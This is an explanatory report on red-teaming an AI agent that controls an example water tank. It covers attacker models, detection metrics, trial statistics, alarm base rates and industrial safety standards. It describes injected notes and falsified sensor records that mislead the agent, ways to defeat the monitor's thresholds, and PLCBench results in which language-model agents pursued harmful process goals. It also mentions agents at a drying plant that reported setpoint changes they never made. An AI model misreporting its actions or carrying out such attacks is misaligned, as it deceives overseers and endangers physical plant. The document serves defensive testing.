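The tester first writes down which channels the attacker can write to, what they can read, how much they know about the defence and how many attempts they get. For the tank, one test might assume a contractor who files notes, and another someone who controls the plant network and knows every threshold. The attacker should also be able to choose when to attack. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, a 2016 paper, assumes an attacker who waits until an attack would do the most damage. At the tank, that would be when the agent has raised the level to 2.4 m and customers have stopped drawing water.

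Next, the tester runs the process without attacks to measure false alarms. If none occur, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about three divided by the length of the run. Showing that false alarms come less than once a month therefore takes about three months of data without one, though the tester can use old recordings. If only a few occur, they give a rough estimate of the rate. In the earlier CUSUM test at the SWaT water plant, about three false alarms in eight hours are consistent with a true average between one an hour and one every 13 hours. The normal run should also include refills, sensor replacements, summer demand and ordinary maintenance notes, because any of these could set off a monitor that has only run on quiet days.

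The tester then runs each attack with the defences switched off. If the tank doesn't overflow or run empty, the attack is too weak to test them. With the defences on, the tester runs each attack alone to see what stops it, then combines it with others. For example, injected setpoint changes halve the time that the slow sensor drift needs to succeed.

Finally, the tester studies the monitor's rules, thresholds and fallback, and designs new attacks to defeat them. After each fix, the tester repeats the old attacks and the false-alarm measurement. The owner should agree in advance how many hours to spend on this work, so that nobody stops at the first good result.

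### Measuring the water as well as the alarms

Five measures cover most of what the owner needs to know. The true level must come from the simulator or from a gauge the attacker cannot reach.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of attacks that raise an alarm, at a fixed false-alarm rate | Alarms that come too late |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of an attack to the alarm | Attacks that never raise one |
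| Largest excursion | Furthest the true level moves from its target | How often it moves that far |
| Time on fallback | Share of running time without the AI, measured with and without attacks | Whether the fallback was safe |
| Safe endings | Share of attacks that cause no harm, detected or not | Near misses |

A monitor can detect one attack faster than another but have a lower detection rate for it. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) tested a watermark-based detector in 75 automated rounds for each of three attacks. The detector took 18.81 seconds on average to detect a replay and 10.17 seconds to detect one of the injection attacks, but its detection ratio was lower for that injection, at about 18%. An owner who compared only the delays would have thought the injection was easier to detect.

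Counting the runs that end safely captures the benefit of defences that work without an alarm. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a controller that restarts at fixed intervals, which limits the harm from an attack even if the detector misses it. The restarts would not protect the tank against a sensor that keeps sending false readings. The paper also treats false alarms as extra attacks, because they interrupt the system in the same way. The time the system spends on fallback is a measure of this interruption.

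The next table compares two monitors in the same four attacks. In each attack, the level sensor falsely reports a steady 1.5 m while the pump runs at full speed. One monitor raises an alarm after ten suspicious readings and the other after two. The fallback then needs 40 seconds to take over and stop the pump. In the simulation, the tester disconnected the float switch so that the switch cannot mask a late response.

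| Starting level | Demand | Highest level, ten-reading monitor | Highest level, two-reading monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | Usual | 2.42 m | 2.18 m |
| 2.0 m | None | 2.70 m | 2.30 m |
| 2.4 m | Usual | 2.82 m | 2.58 m |
| 2.4 m | None | Overflow, 1 m³ spilled | 2.70 m |

Both monitors detect 100% of the attacks, but the slower one still lets the tank overflow in one case out of four. If the fallback also read the false level sensor, the tank would overflow in all eight runs, and the detection rate would still be 100%.

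Conversely, if an injected note makes the agent raise the setpoint to 2.3 m, the change is within the limits and no alarm sounds. This counts as a failure in the detection rate, although the water stays 0.7 m below the rim.

### From an accepted command to a physical effect

A test can also mislead if it counts commands instead of their effects. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by giving language-model agents network access to a PLC and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full. Four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers were each connected in turn to four simulated processes. Five models each attempted every combination three times, for 240 runs in total. In each run, the agent had up to an hour and 100 actions, and had to work out for itself how to communicate with the PLC.

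A separate evaluator scored each run afterwards by fixed rules, using network traffic, PLC records and the simulator's record of the process. It did not use the agent's account of what it had achieved, a sensible precaution given that the agents in the South Korean drying plant reported setpoint changes they had never made.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The agent found the PLC's service | 191 |
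| The agent read a value | 142 |
| The PLC accepted a write | 141 |
| The write changed a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| The process stayed in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| The process stayed in the full target condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The PLC accepted a write in 141 runs, but the agent held the harmful condition for 30 seconds in only 75, or 53% of them. A tester who counted accepted writes would have reported almost twice as many successful attacks. In many of the other runs, the controller or its protection logic reversed the effect of the write, or the agent failed to control two linked quantities at once.

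Counting how often the protection activates would have caused the opposite error. In the single-tank process, protection started at 90% full, but the harmful condition began at 85%. The agent changed a relevant value in 34 runs, and in 25 of those the tank stayed above 85% for 30 seconds. The example tank has a similar gap. A level of 2.7 m does not trigger the float switch, but it leaves only 60 seconds before overflow if the pump runs at full speed with no demand. The tester should therefore define harm from the process before looking at the alarm thresholds.

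The results depended heavily on which model attacked. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15. Testing with only the weakest model would have put the risk at about 10%. More detailed readings from inside the process also helped the agents. When Zhou and colleagues provided them in 90 matched runs, the share of runs that went from a relevant write to sustained harm rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. A tester should therefore let the attacker see the operators' screens unless the owner can prove that a real attacker could not see them.

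*PLCBench* tested no monitors, fallbacks or human operators, and its agents attacked the PLC directly instead of misleading an AI that controlled it. Its success rates therefore do not apply to the example tank, but its method does. Before including each combination in the study, the researchers left the process alone for an hour to confirm that it did not reach the harmful condition by itself. They also ran their own script to confirm that an attacker could bring about that condition.

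### What no successes in 180 trials proves

Suppose the tester runs one kind of attack 180 times and it never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound for *n* independent trials without a success is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in all 180 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1.7%. An attack that succeeded that often would fail 180 times in a row only about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successes.

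An attack success rate of 1.7% may be too high if the attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 81%. The clean result cannot rule out a risk this high, though the true risk may be lower.

The formula also holds only if the trials are independent, and repeats of the same setup often are not. The *PLCBench* runs covered 80 combinations of model, PLC and process, with three attempts at each. If every attempt had the same 31.3% chance of success, about 26 combinations would have failed all three attempts and two would have succeeded in all three. In fact, 42 failed all three and 12 succeeded in all three. If a tester's 180 trials were five repeats of each of 36 setups, and the repeats always gave the same result, the tester would effectively have 36 trials and an upper bound of 8%.

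Repeated trials of one attack do not bound the success rate of another that the tester did not try. The tank's control system could reject an order to hold 3.1 m a thousand times and still accept the false sensor-test record. Searching for new attacks gives a different kind of evidence, which depends on the tester's skill, knowledge and time. A reviewer can judge how thorough the search was, but not express that as a percentage.

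### Why most alarms will be false

Even a monitor that does well in these tests will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the tank's monitor makes one decision an hour, or 8,760 a year, and someone attacks the tank once a year. The monitor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. The chance that an alarm is real is:

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

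Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of hours with an attack. The operators get about nine false alarms and one real alarm a year, so about 10% of alarms are real. With one attack every ten years, about 1% would be real.

The same monitor looks far better in a test where half of the hours contain an attack, because 99.9% of its alarms are real. A reviewer should disregard this percentage unless the test had a realistic share of hours with attacks.

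Catching every attack would leave the chance that an alarm is real at about 10%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 53%. A second, independent check would help even more. If the separately wired pressure gauge confirmed 99% of real attacks and only 1% of false alarms, a confirmed alarm would be real about 92% of the time. The operators should therefore read the gauge after every alarm, even if the previous nine that year were false.

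### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Under it, owners and suppliers analyse the hazards, decide how reliable each safety function must be, and manage that function from design to retirement. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the second edition as current and gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. Voting on part 1 of the new edition is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

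The new edition requires the hazard analysis to consider malicious acts but leaves protection against them to other standards. An earlier draft, on the website of the British standards body BSI, sorts software, including AI, into technology classes. The draft can be used alone for the first class, but for the second it must be used with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions.

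That specification is still in development. It follows a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), and covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around an AI, as at the tank. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 gives examples, and the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. BSI describes part 3 as including only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

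IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility rail cyber-security certified* explains that the standard addresses policies, whole systems and individual components, and that its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attacks by nation states. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) adds guidance on internet-connected industrial devices and says that the committee is updating the standard for emerging technologies. A 2025 report from the International Society of Automation (ISA) helps plant owners run and validate their security programmes.

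ISA (2025) also recommends IEC 62443 as a framework for industrial AI. The standard can help an owner keep intruders off the plant network, but it would not stop a contractor with a valid login from filing the false sensor-test record.

The closest match to the tank's monitor and fallback is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). ASTM, an American standards body, wrote it mainly for drones. In one of its examples, the untrusted controller is the human pilot of an F-16 fighter, and a system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

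F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery. They may use the system only in conditions where a monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can deal with it. At the tank, this would rule out levels above 2.80 m with the pump at full speed. The standard also advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching.

The ASTM standard also calls for checks on incoming data, such as whether independent measurements agree with a model of the system. An attacker who falsified the level and flow readings together could pass these checks. The standard's main text mentions security only in its list of keywords. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

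A certificate under any of these standards is therefore useful evidence about reliability, access or design, but the owner still needs a separate test with hostile input to the AI.

### Evidence a reviewer should ask to see

- The list of inputs and outputs, marked to show which channels the test attacker could write and why the others count as trusted.
- The length and conditions of the normal run, with every false alarm.
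- Results for each attack with the defences off, to show that it can cause harm.
- A log of each attack with the true level, the time of the alarm and the time the pump stopped.
- All five measures, taken at the thresholds the plant will use.
- The number of trials and of different setups, with an upper bound wherever no attack succeeded.
- An account of who redesigned the attacks, what they knew, how long they spent and what worked before the last fix.
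- A wiring and network diagram that shows what the AI, monitor and fallback share.
- Measured times for the switch to the fallback and for the pump to stop, and the longest the plant can safely run on the fallback.
- The versions of the model, prompt and control software tested, with a list of changes that would require a new test.
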